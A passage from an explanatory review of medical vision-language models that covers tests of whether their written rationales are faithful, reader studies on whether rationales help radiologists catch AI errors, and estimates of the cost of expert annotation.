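This doesn't show that the models relied on the wrong regions. The traces cover a radiologist's whole search, including normal areas, so a model that relied only on the lesion would match them poorly. A close match would also be weak evidence, since two maps can both be bright over the lungs for unrelated reasons. Grad-CAM also measures the effect of small changes, which can be very different from the effect of removing a region.

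*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared heatmaps from chest X-ray models with the effect of hiding small patches of the image. The heatmaps overlapped with radiologist-marked regions no better than shifted or random regions did. For one model, LLaVA-RAD, the heatmap did correlate with the effect of hiding patches. But removing the image entirely left 99.1% of its answers unchanged, so almost no patch mattered and the correlation meant very little.

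Maps are still useful for identifying features a model may be relying on, such as the outline of the brain in the Alzheimer's study by Tinauer and colleagues. But the stronger evidence in that study came from changing the images.

### Editing the model's reasoning

The tests so far concern the link between the image and the output. Bhowal and colleagues instead tested the link between the reasoning and the answer in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, asking each model 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD. Their main results cover the closed questions, which were mostly yes/no and made up about half of the total.

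Each model first gave an answer with its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the size or side of a finding, and stated which answer the edited version implied. The researchers kept the cases where the implied answer differed from the model's original answer. They tested the edited reasoning in two ways. First, they gave it to the model as "Evidence" in a new prompt. Second, they put it in place of the model's own reasoning and let the model write only the answer.

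| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med followed it | MedGemma followed it |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As its own preceding text | 73.5% | 61.6% |

The same model can therefore look mostly unfaithful or mostly faithful depending on the method. The lower row is closer to normal use, where the reasoning comes just before the answer.

A model might also follow the text because it defers to any text it receives, so Bhowal and colleagues ran several controls on the "Evidence" version. This table shows how often the answer changed at all. For LLaVA-Med, that was slightly more often than it changed to the implied answer.

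| Version of the prompt | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reworded, with the same facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| One detail changed, with an instruction to rely on the evidence | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| One detail changed, without that instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| One detail changed, with the instruction but a grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |

Rewording had almost no effect, so the models were reacting to the changed fact. Instruction-following explains about a sixth of MedGemma's changes and none of LLaVA-Med's. Attributing the same text to a senior radiologist rather than a medical student changed the rates by less than 4 points in either model. LLaVA-Med changed its answer only 18% of the time when the prompt called the text the model's own earlier finding, although it usually followed the same text when the text actually appeared in place of that finding.

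MedGemma followed the false detail more often when a grey image replaced the real one, so the real image must have kept it from following the detail in some cases. A score of 100% therefore wouldn't be ideal, because a model that always follows its reasoning is perfectly faithful to the text but never uses the image to correct a mistake in the text.

The main weakness of the test is that the reasoning was very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is that it appears enlarged, changing the reasoning practically changes the answer. About 60% of the LLaVA-Med edits and 40% of the MedGemma edits changed whether something was present or absent, and the models followed these most often (86% and 74% when the text was presented as their own). Without these edits, the rates fall to about 55% and 52%. When the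 text was presented as evidence, both models followed edits that swapped left and right least often, at 3% and 26%. When it was presented as their own, the rates rose to 17% and 47%, which was still the lowest for LLaVA-Med but not for MedGemma. There were only 29 left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but if this result holds up, a doctor shouldn't assume that the side named in a rationale played any part in the answer.

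The test also can't show how the model reached its answer in the original response. The model may have based that answer on the image and written reasoning to match, yet still follow different reasoning when someone inserts it.

No one seems to have run this test on models that differ only in whether experts or another model wrote their training rationales. ExGra-Med's accuracy jumped to 99% when it received the doctors' boxes and descriptions, which suggests that its diagnosis depends heavily on the text before it. But there is no matching result for the version trained on GPT-4.1's steps, which may depend on its text just as much. The CheXthought model trained with traces is public, so other researchers could at least start by testing that.

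### Checking the logic

Radiology reports usually describe the image in a findings section and give the diagnosis in an impression. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) check whether the impression follows from the findings.

A language model turns the findings into a list of true and false statements, treating anything the report doesn't mention as false. GPT-5.2 drafted a set of diagnostic rules, K, which clinicians then corrected. For each diagnosis d, a program called Z3 looks for a way to make all of the following true at once:

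findings AND K AND NOT d

Suppose that, under one rule, blunting of the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner at the bottom of the lung, means fluid around the lung. If the findings include blunting, "no fluid" contradicts them, so Z3 finds no solution and the diagnosis is supported. If the findings don't include blunting or any other sufficient sign, "no fluid" is possible and the diagnosis is unsupported. The same check can reveal a diagnosis that follows from the findings but is missing from the impression.

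The seven models tested failed in different ways. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 94% of the diagnoses it gave followed from its findings (precision), but it gave only 43% of the diagnoses that followed from them (recall). LLaVA-Vicuna-7B did badly on both, with 47% precision and 20% recall. The paper also reports "soundness" of at least 95% for every model. It defines soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support, which should be the same as precision. The paper doesn't explain why the two differ so much, and the higher figures may give too favourable an impression.

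Singh and colleagues then deleted the unsupported diagnoses and compared the rest with the datasets' labels. Precision rose for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and recall fell by 1 to 9 points. Whether this filtering is worthwhile depends on the model and the data. On one dataset, it removed many of MedGemma-27B's correct diagnoses, lowering recall by 6 points, and raised precision by only 0.2 points.

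The guarantee holds only if the findings are true, the rules are right and the translation into logic is accurate, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They checked 100 translations and found no errors, which supports the last condition, but Z3 has no access to the image, so it can't check whether the findings are true. In *Mirage*, GPT-5 reported clear lungs, no fluid and a normal heart on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. That report would pass because its conclusion is consistent with its findings.

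## Whether written reasoning helps clinicians catch errors

A doctor can check a model's written reasoning against the scan, which a program that checks only the report's logic can't do. If a model writes that the choroid fissure is wide and the doctor sees a normal one, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis. This is the main safety argument for written reasoning, and it depends on how doctors use the text in practice.

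Much of the research measures whether explanations make doctors trust AI more, rather than whether they help doctors catch errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a 2024 review, covers seven such studies in medical imaging, and in four of them explanations raised perceived trust. But higher trust only helps if doctors place it in the right diagnoses, and an explanation can make wrong diagnoses more convincing too.

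Rationales can raise doctors' average accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without rationales, doctors reach the correct diagnosis in 68 of those 80 cases and in 12 of the 20 where the model is wrong. With rationales, they are correct in 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. Their total accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but they also make a wrong diagnosis in 12 of the cases where the model is wrong, up from 8. A reader study therefore has to include cases with wrong advice and report the results for them separately.

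### Two radiologists and ten X-rays

Myronenko and colleagues tested NV-Reason-CXR, the model trained on reports rewritten in the style of radiologists thinking aloud. The test involved two experienced radiologists and ten chest X-rays, eight of them abnormal. The radiologists first reported each X-ray without AI. After a short distraction, they saw it again with a list of the abnormalities the model had predicted. After another distraction, they saw it a third time with the model's full reasoning and a ready-made structured report that they could copy and edit.

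The radiologists felt more confident with AI. Their confidence was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with the full reasoning than with the list alone. Reports on abnormal X-rays took about 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning, compared with 5.5 minutes without AI. Normal X-rays took about the same time either way.

The time saved can't be attributed to the reasoning, because the radiologists had already seen each X-ray twice and no longer had to dictate a report. They also probably either skimmed the reasoning or relied on what they remembered of the X-ray. Myronenko and colleagues put a useful rationale at 600 to 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves half a minute for checking the image and editing the report.

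The abstract says that the reasoning "supported error auditing", but the study didn't measure how often the radiologists caught errors. It included a condition without rationales, but no deliberately wrong outputs. Its only evidence on errors is a few examples and survey answers. In one example, the model reported a tube that wasn't there, and a radiologist noticed. In another, the model identified a shifted windpipe that a radiologist had overlooked. Both radiologists mostly agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but this is weak evidence because people who have been misled usually don't know it.

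### Text rationales when the diagnosis is wrong

The largest recent experiment with radiologists is Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases, which included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output in one format per group, which was either a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step rationale.

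Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support this very well:

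| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full rationale as with the short answer, which gave hardly any explanation, though the rationale looks much safer than the ranked list. The clearest difference is in the second row, where radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses with the full rationale, even though the explanations were flawed. This is good for patients, but it suggests that the radiologists weren't treating errors in the steps as a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

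These figures are imprecise because the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, or about 100 readings. The study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction. The set of wrong cases also differed between formats. GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step (16 of 20, compared with 15), which explains some of the accuracy gain, though the rationale group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. The case descriptions could also state the main imaging findings, such as a mass in the eye socket, so radiologists could check part of the rationale without interpreting the image.

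Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared text explanations with image-based ones. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with an AI suggestion that was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the model, a quarter with a short text explanation, and a quarter with both.

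Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still liked the text best. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

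The text misled people even though it came from a model trained on explanations that radiologists had written in real reports. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much correct information each explanation contained. When the diagnosis was wrong but the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave explanations that the radiologists had rated highly.

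Expert-verified steps may not always make a model safer to use. If expert supervision improves the descriptions more than the diagnoses, the remaining wrong diagnoses will come with better descriptions, and doctors may find them harder to reject.

A later study of chest imaging had similar results. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers evaluate 100 cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions when the rationales were better, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones, with an odds ratio of 1.71. For readers who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, that would raise the rate to about 42%. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers didn't assign rationale quality at random, though,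 so readers may have accepted wrong diagnoses with good rationales because those diagnoses were more reasonable mistakes.

Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians written questions that did not rely on image reading. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, compared with only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so those already doubting their answer may have been more likely to think a source supported the AI.

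### Marked regions and heatmaps

Earlier studies mostly tested explanations shown on the image, with mixed results. Some can't be used to judge whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, for example, tested only correct advice, so there were no AI errors to catch.

In November 2024, RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reported a comparison of local explanations, which point to parts of the patient's image, with global ones, which describe how the AI reaches its decisions in general. When the AI's advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations therefore helped doctors accept correct advice but didn't help them reject wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable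 AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

The most favourable result comes from a 2026 mammography study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision, they followed the changed grade in 36.1% of cases. With a heatmap, this fell to 17.8%.

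That is a large improvement, but the heatmap sessions always came last, so practice could explain part of it. The heatmaps may also have revealed the manipulation. If they came from the original model, they would still have matched its original grade, and a radiologist could have noticed that they didn't fit the altered one. A real error may affect both the grade and the heatmap, leaving no such mismatch to notice.

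The article recommends that radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's output, but on its own this barely helped in the study. Without heatmaps, radiologists who had already made a decision still changed it towards the wrong grade in 33.9% of cases.

### Which steps a reader can check

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this easily. The steps of a diagnostic rationale vary considerably in how easily they let a clinician verify the diagnosis.

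A misplaced box is the easiest error to see. If the model's text describes the hippocampus but the box is around the forehead, a doctor needs only a second to notice. Smaller errors are less obvious, and a doctor might reasonably accept the synthetic box in the invented record, which covers half of the correct region.

A missing box is much harder to notice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A rationale with one well-placed box could similarly draw the doctor's attention away from a second abnormality.

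Checking a description takes more work, and the amount depends on the error. A doctor can look for the "small lesion pressing on the temporal lobe" and see that there isn't one. It is harder to reject a description of a fissure as "moderately widened", because a doctor who has just read it may well see the fissure that way.

A doctor can verify a bare grade only by grading the scan again, ideally without having seen the model's answer. Yet a bare grade can be persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

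Very large errors may be easier for experienced readers to reject. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Wrong estimates, which differed from those that fitted the case by at least 33 percentage points, lowered the accuracy of junior residents' management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% but hardly affected advanced residents (90.7% and 89.3%). An error of one grade on a scale from 0 to 4 is within the range of ordinary disagreement between doctors, so even an expert may accept it.

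The written steps can also expose a wrong grade by contradicting it. If the model describes the features of Scheltens grade 2 and then writes 3, a doctor can spot the mismatch without looking at the scan. The same goes for a diagnosis that doesn't fit the grade and the patient's age. But if the model exaggerates the features to match the wrong grade, the rationale is consistent and doesn't reveal the error.

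Doctors may give consistency too much weight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them didn't change people's decisions. Judging car prices is very different from radiology, but clinicians could make the same mistake with the steps of a rationale. A matching box, description and grade may look like three pieces of evidence, although one model produced them all and based each on the one before.

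### When an error in a step is a useful warning

Spotting an error in a step helps only if such errors are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a model gets 40% of its diagnoses wrong, and misplaces the box in 70% of those cases but also in 50% of the cases it gets right. The chance that the diagnosis is wrong, given a misplaced box, is:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 48%

A doctor can find a real error in the model's description and still learn almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is right. But if 40% of diagnoses are wrong, and the description is false in 90% of those cases and only 10% of the others, a false description raises the chance that the diagnosis is wrong from 40% to 86%.

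Kayser and colleagues found that text and heatmaps together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation when the correctness of the explanation matched that of the diagnosis. When the two didn't match, heatmaps alone made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation.

Helping clinicians catch errors may be the best argument for expert supervision from the reader's point of view. A model trained on invented lesions will probably describe some even when its diagnosis is right, and doctors who see many harmless errors may start to ignore them. In S-Chain, the doctors' boxes and descriptions removed nearly all of the model's wrong diagnoses, so the model's own descriptions would be worth checking. However, a doctor who can reliably tell whether a description is wrong could probably have graded the scan without the model, while a less experienced doctor, who needs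 more help, is less able to check it.

### The missing comparison

No published reader study seems to have compared doctors using a model trained on expert rationales with doctors using one trained on synthetic rationales. Radiologists in the CheXthought study scored the reasoning of both kinds of model, but scoring reasoning is a different task from using it to make a diagnosis.

A direct test could randomly assign doctors to see one model's rationale, the other's, or none. It would use X-rays for which both models give the same diagnosis, with a known share of those diagnoses wrong. The main result would be how often each group accepts the wrong diagnoses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 20%, the study would need about 290 readings of wrong diagnoses per group. If each doctor read 20 such cases, each group would need about 15 doctors, and somewhat more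 because readings by the same doctor or of the same case aren't independent.

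## What step-level annotation costs

Published figures for expert time range from 450 to about 11,900 hours per dataset. They cover different kinds of work, and only the CheXthought figure is based on software-recorded times for each rationale.

### Counting the hours

Le-Duc and colleagues estimate that S-Chain took about 2,100 hours of expert labour, but most of that wasn't medical. Fifteen linguists each spent roughly 100 hours correcting translations, or 1,500 hours in total, which leaves about 600 for the doctors. Each linguist had about 48,000 question-answer pairs to review, or 7.5 seconds per pair. That pace is probably feasible only because so many of the descriptions repeat.

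The doctors' 600 hours don't follow from the stated 5 minutes per slice:

- One doctor per slice: 12,000 × 5 / 60 = 1,000 hours
- Three doctors per slice: 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 hours

If 600 hours is the total for all three doctors, they had 3 minutes per slice between them. If each doctor worked 600 hours, the total would be 1,800 hours, which is still only 3 minutes per reading. The 5-minute figure is an estimate based partly on earlier studies, and it may not include choosing the slices or settling disagreements. Anyone planning a similar dataset with three independent readers should budget for 3,000 hours.

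For CheXthought, the mean time per rationale was 6.9 minutes, so 103,592 rationales took about 11,900 hours, or 24 hours per annotator. A total has to be calculated from the mean, not the median of 5.3 minutes, which would give 9,150 hours. Some of the longest sessions may be browsers left open, which would inflate the total. The total also excludes the review by 20 senior radiologists. Sharma and colleagues don't say how long that review took, but at an assumed one minute per rationale, it would add 1,700 hours.

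Sambara and colleagues report that 3DReasonKnee took over 450 hours, including both outlining the scans and writing the reasoning steps. But outlining 100 scans at 4.5 hours each takes 450 hours, so the reasoning must account for very little of the total. The 450 hours average 3.3 seconds for each of the 494,000 records. The dataset took so little time per record because software drew most of the boxes and an earlier study had already paid experts to grade the knees.

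Training on the cheap reasoning steps didn't improve overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B graded 61.3% of the knee features correctly when trained without the steps and 58.8% with them. A second model, Med3DVLM, fell from 59.6% to 58.1% overall. It did slightly better with the steps in four of the five categories, though, so one of its overall figures may be wrong.

### From hours to dollars

None of these three projects reports what it paid its doctors, so the estimates below use American wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that a quarter of radiologists earned less than $99.25 an hour in May 2023. WageDex's *Career Outlook* gives a median of about $421,000 a year for May 2025, based on the Bureau's data. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* cites a higher figure, self-reported pay of $571,749 in 2025. These annual figures come to about $202 and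 $275 an hour, using the 2,080-hour working year from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Dataset | Doctors' hours | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour | At $275 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DReasonKnee | 450 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $124,000 |
| S-Chain, as reported | 600 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $165,000 |
| S-Chain, one reader at 5 minutes | 1,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $275,000 |
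| S-Chain, three readers at 5 minutes | 3,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $825,000 |
| CheXthought, before review | 11,900 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |

These are estimates of what the time would cost in the United States, not of what anyone spent. Many of the annotators work in countries with lower pay, but the Bureau's wages exclude employers' spending on benefits. Pay also depends on the workplace. *Radiologist pay, by workplace*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists mean hourly pay of $123.64 in scientific research and $218.40 in outpatient centres.

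Model prices change often, so the comparison with synthetic rationales needs an assumed price, here $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The median CheXthought rationale has 117 words, or about 160 tokens. Allowing 2,000 output tokens leaves room for reasoning that the model doesn't show, and another 2,000 input tokens should cover the image and instructions:

2,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.06 per rationale

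Generating 103,592 rationales would then cost about $6,200, compared with $2.4 million for the human ones at $200 an hour. Even if the true model price were ten times higher, the human rationales would cost nearly 40 times as much. Under the same assumptions, generation for S-Chain, which called GPT-4.1 three times per slice, would cost about $2,200 in total.

The cost gap between model-generated rationales and expert-verified steps shrinks quickly once experts check the model's output. At $200 an hour, spending one minute checking each rationale would cost about $345,000, or 55 times as much as generating the text. The budget for a synthetic dataset therefore depends almost entirely on how much of it experts check.

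### Authorship and trainees

Projects can offer authorship credit instead of money for much of this work. Sharma and colleagues name a large consortium of radiologists on the CheXthought paper and don't mention paying the annotators. Authorship lowers the cash cost, but annotators still have to take the hours from clinical work, training or free time. It also rewards building a dataset more than maintaining one, because correcting old annotations seldom leads to another paper.

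Trainees are cheaper too. The lowest-paid tenth of American radiologists earned $38.34 an hour or less in 2023, which is probably close to what a resident earns. Suppose CheXthought's residents and fellows, who produced 65.5% of the rationales, cost $38 an hour and the qualified radiologists cost $200. If both groups took the same average time, the total would be:

4,100 hours × $200 + 7,800 hours × $38 = about $1.1 million

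That is less than half the cost at $200 for everyone. The trainees weren't much slower than qualified radiologists, with median times of 4.6 to 6.0 minutes across the training levels, compared with 5.0 minutes for the radiologists.

It is unclear whether trainees annotated as well as qualified radiologists. Findings matched the original report 71.2% of the time for fellows, 65–68% for residents and 61.4% for qualified radiologists. All annotators could open the report, and trainees may have relied on it more, while qualified radiologists may have been more willing to disagree with it. Agreement among readers, however, rose with experience. It would be sensible for trainees to annotate most cases and for senior radiologists to read the test set.

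### Costs beyond the annotators' time

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of an important disease. In *PadChest-GR*, Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) had 14 radiologists draw boxes on chest X-rays for the findings in existing reports. The dataset has 4,555 studies, but only 10 of its images show a pneumothorax. In CheXthought, lung lesions such as nodules and masses account for only 347 mentions. At that rate, collecting 1,000 mentions would take about 300,000 rationales and 34,000 hours. Using the reports to select X-rays with lesions would take far less time, but the dataset would no longer show how common lesions are. S-Chain covers only one group of diseases, so extending it to strokes or tumours would require new guidelines and annotations.

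Grading criteria also change. If experts revise the score at which atrophy counts as abnormal, software can update S-Chain's records from the stored grades. If they redefine the grades, a doctor has to look at the slices again, which would take about 1,000 hours at 5 minutes per slice. The linguists would then need to correct any changed descriptions in 15 languages. In 3DReasonKnee, one surgeon could rewrite the 62 templates fairly quickly, but a new grading system would require rereading 7,970 scans.

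Reusing existing annotations saves the most time. Fan and colleagues took 3,230 of their 10,068 studies from *PadChest-GR*, whose radiologists had already checked the findings and drawn the boxes. But access to medical images is often restricted. *PadChest-GR* is available only on request, and *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for medical AI agents, notes that users of the MIMIC-CXR collection need credentials from PhysioNet, which hosts it. Privacy can also limit a project's choice of models. Castro and colleagues processed their reports with GPT-4 in a private cloud installation, which may cost more than the public service.

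### Five ways to spend 500 hours

At $200 an hour, 500 expert hours cost $100,000. The table shows how many chest X-rays those hours would cover under five designs, based on CheXthought's 6.9 minutes for a full rationale. The times for checking drafts and drawing boxes are assumptions.

| Design | Expert time per X-ray | X-rays covered |
|---|---|---|
| Full annotation by one reader | 6.9 minutes | 4,350 |
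| Correction of model drafts | 2.7 to 4.9 minutes | 6,100 to 11,200 |
| Boxes only | 1 minute | 30,000 |
| Two readers, plus three more on disputed cases | 18.9 minutes | 1,590 |
| Expert test set, synthetic training data | 20.7 minutes per test case, 2 minutes per checked training case | 1,000 test cases and 4,650 checked training cases |

Full annotation doesn't depend on a model's initial output. It is the best choice when models describe the images badly, as GPT-4.1 did with brain MRI. The main risk is that the few annotated cases are too similar. At S-Chain's 193 slices per patient, 6,000 slices (500 hours at 5 minutes each) would come from only 31 patients. Annotating 10 slices from each of 600 patients would take the same time and teach a model much more about how patients differ.

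Existing reports are also an alternative to full annotation, and they were about as good as human rationales alone for training the CheXthought model. The clear gain came from the cursor traces, which the annotators produced in the same hours as the rationales.

Correcting drafts covers more cases, but it is unclear how many more because hardly anyone has timed it. Ding and colleagues write that their model greatly accelerated the work but give no times. Myronenko and colleagues used a language model to correct transcripts of radiologists' speech, and report only that this "substantially reduced" manual edits.

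The estimate in the table assumes 2 minutes to check a draft, 3 more to edit it and 6.9 more to replace it. In Ding and colleagues' exam questions, experts edited 16% of the rationales and discarded 3%. With those rates, the average is:

2 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.03 × 6.9 = 2.7 minutes

Drafts about images are probably worse. If experts had to edit half of them and replace a fifth, the average would be 4.9 minutes. The closest real measurement comes from a small reader study by Myronenko and colleagues, in which reports on abnormal X-rays took 2.5 minutes with the model's draft and 5.5 minutes without it. The same ratio would give 9,600 cases here, but the radiologists in that study had already seen each X-ray twice.

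The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each check takes 2 minutes, which may not be long enough to read the whole image. If a check takes 5 minutes, 500 hours cover only 5,300 cases even with Ding and colleagues' low error rates, about a fifth more than writing every rationale from scratch. So most of the saving comes from not reading the whole image, which is how reviewers would catch missed findings.

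Model-written drafts can also need a lot of correction. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 211 diagnostic cases, GPT-5.2 drafted a template for each case, and errors were common enough that physicians had to actively correct them. Asking experts only for a verdict is quicker. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 radiologists looked at X-rays and marked whether they agreed fully, mostly or not at all with labels a model had extracted from the reports. This works for a list of findings, but a rating of "agree mostly" gives little indication of which step of a rationale is wrong.

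**Drawing only boxes** makes the most sense when the images already have reports. Castro and colleagues linked each box to a sentence from the report, so they had a location and a radiologist's description without anyone writing new text. But 11.7% of the positive findings had no box, mostly because they were too diffuse, and when two radiologists both drew boxes for a finding, the median IoU was only 0.53.

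A correct location also doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. When Sambara and colleagues cropped the knee scans to the correct region, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 55.6%, but its accuracy on the meniscus fell from 29.7% to 16.6%. One minute per image would also be far too little for three-dimensional outlines, which take 4.5 hours per scan, so 500 hours would cover only 111 knees.

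**Extra readers on disputed cases** give the best picture of where experts disagree. In *PadChest-GR*, two radiologists first checked each study for problems with the image, the report or the list of findings. They disagreed on 989 studies, about a quarter of the 4,000 abnormal ones, and three senior radiologists reviewed those. At the same dispute rate, a case needs 2.74 readings on average, compared with 5 if all five radiologists read every case. The dispute rate could well be higher for full rationales, which give readers more to disagree about.

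This design misses cases where the first two readers make the same mistake. Adding more readers doesn't always settle a dispute either. In *DDX-TRACE*, 20 of the 211 cases were still contradictory after a senior physician's review.

A model that predicts disagreement could help choose which images get a second reader. Sharma and colleagues trained one whose average prediction, 36.0%, was close to the observed 31.8%. But a model can get the average right and still fail to pick out the disputed images, and this one overestimated by 12.8 points the disagreement about whether an X-ray was normal.

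**An expert test set with synthetic training data** uses 345 hours for three independent readings of 1,000 X-rays. The remaining 155 hours are enough to check 4,650 synthetic rationales at 2 minutes each. If each X-ray comes from a different patient, a model's accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, far smaller than is possible with S-Chain's nine test patients.

In two projects with text records, experts checked only part of the data. For *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), ten physicians annotated 20 case reports each, with two physicians per report. The researchers used these 100 reports to develop and validate a model that then annotated all 7,102, so the physicians read only 1.4% of the collection. For *ClinicalMC* (2026), clinicians reviewed a random 30% of synthetic patient records and sent back faulty ones until at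 least 95% of the sample passed. If 5% of the unread records are also faulty, those faulty records make up 3.5% of the whole dataset.

The test set will reveal whether the synthetic rationales put lesions in the wrong place, but the project may have no annotation hours left to fix them. The test set also has to cover the reasoning steps, not only the diagnoses. *HealthAgentBench* offers a way to extend such a test with little annotation time. Three radiologists confirmed that ten reports were free of errors, and the researchers then planted known mistakes, such as a swapped side or a changed severity, for AI agents to find and correct.

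For most projects, the first 500 hours seem best spent on an expert test set, because without one nobody can tell whether any other work improved the model. The exception is a task where current models can't describe the images at all, because their rationales would be poor training data however little they cost.

A short pilot would replace the most uncertain assumptions with measurements. By the estimates above, writing 50 rationales from scratch and correcting 50 drafts, some with planted errors, would take about 10 hours, or 2% of the budget.
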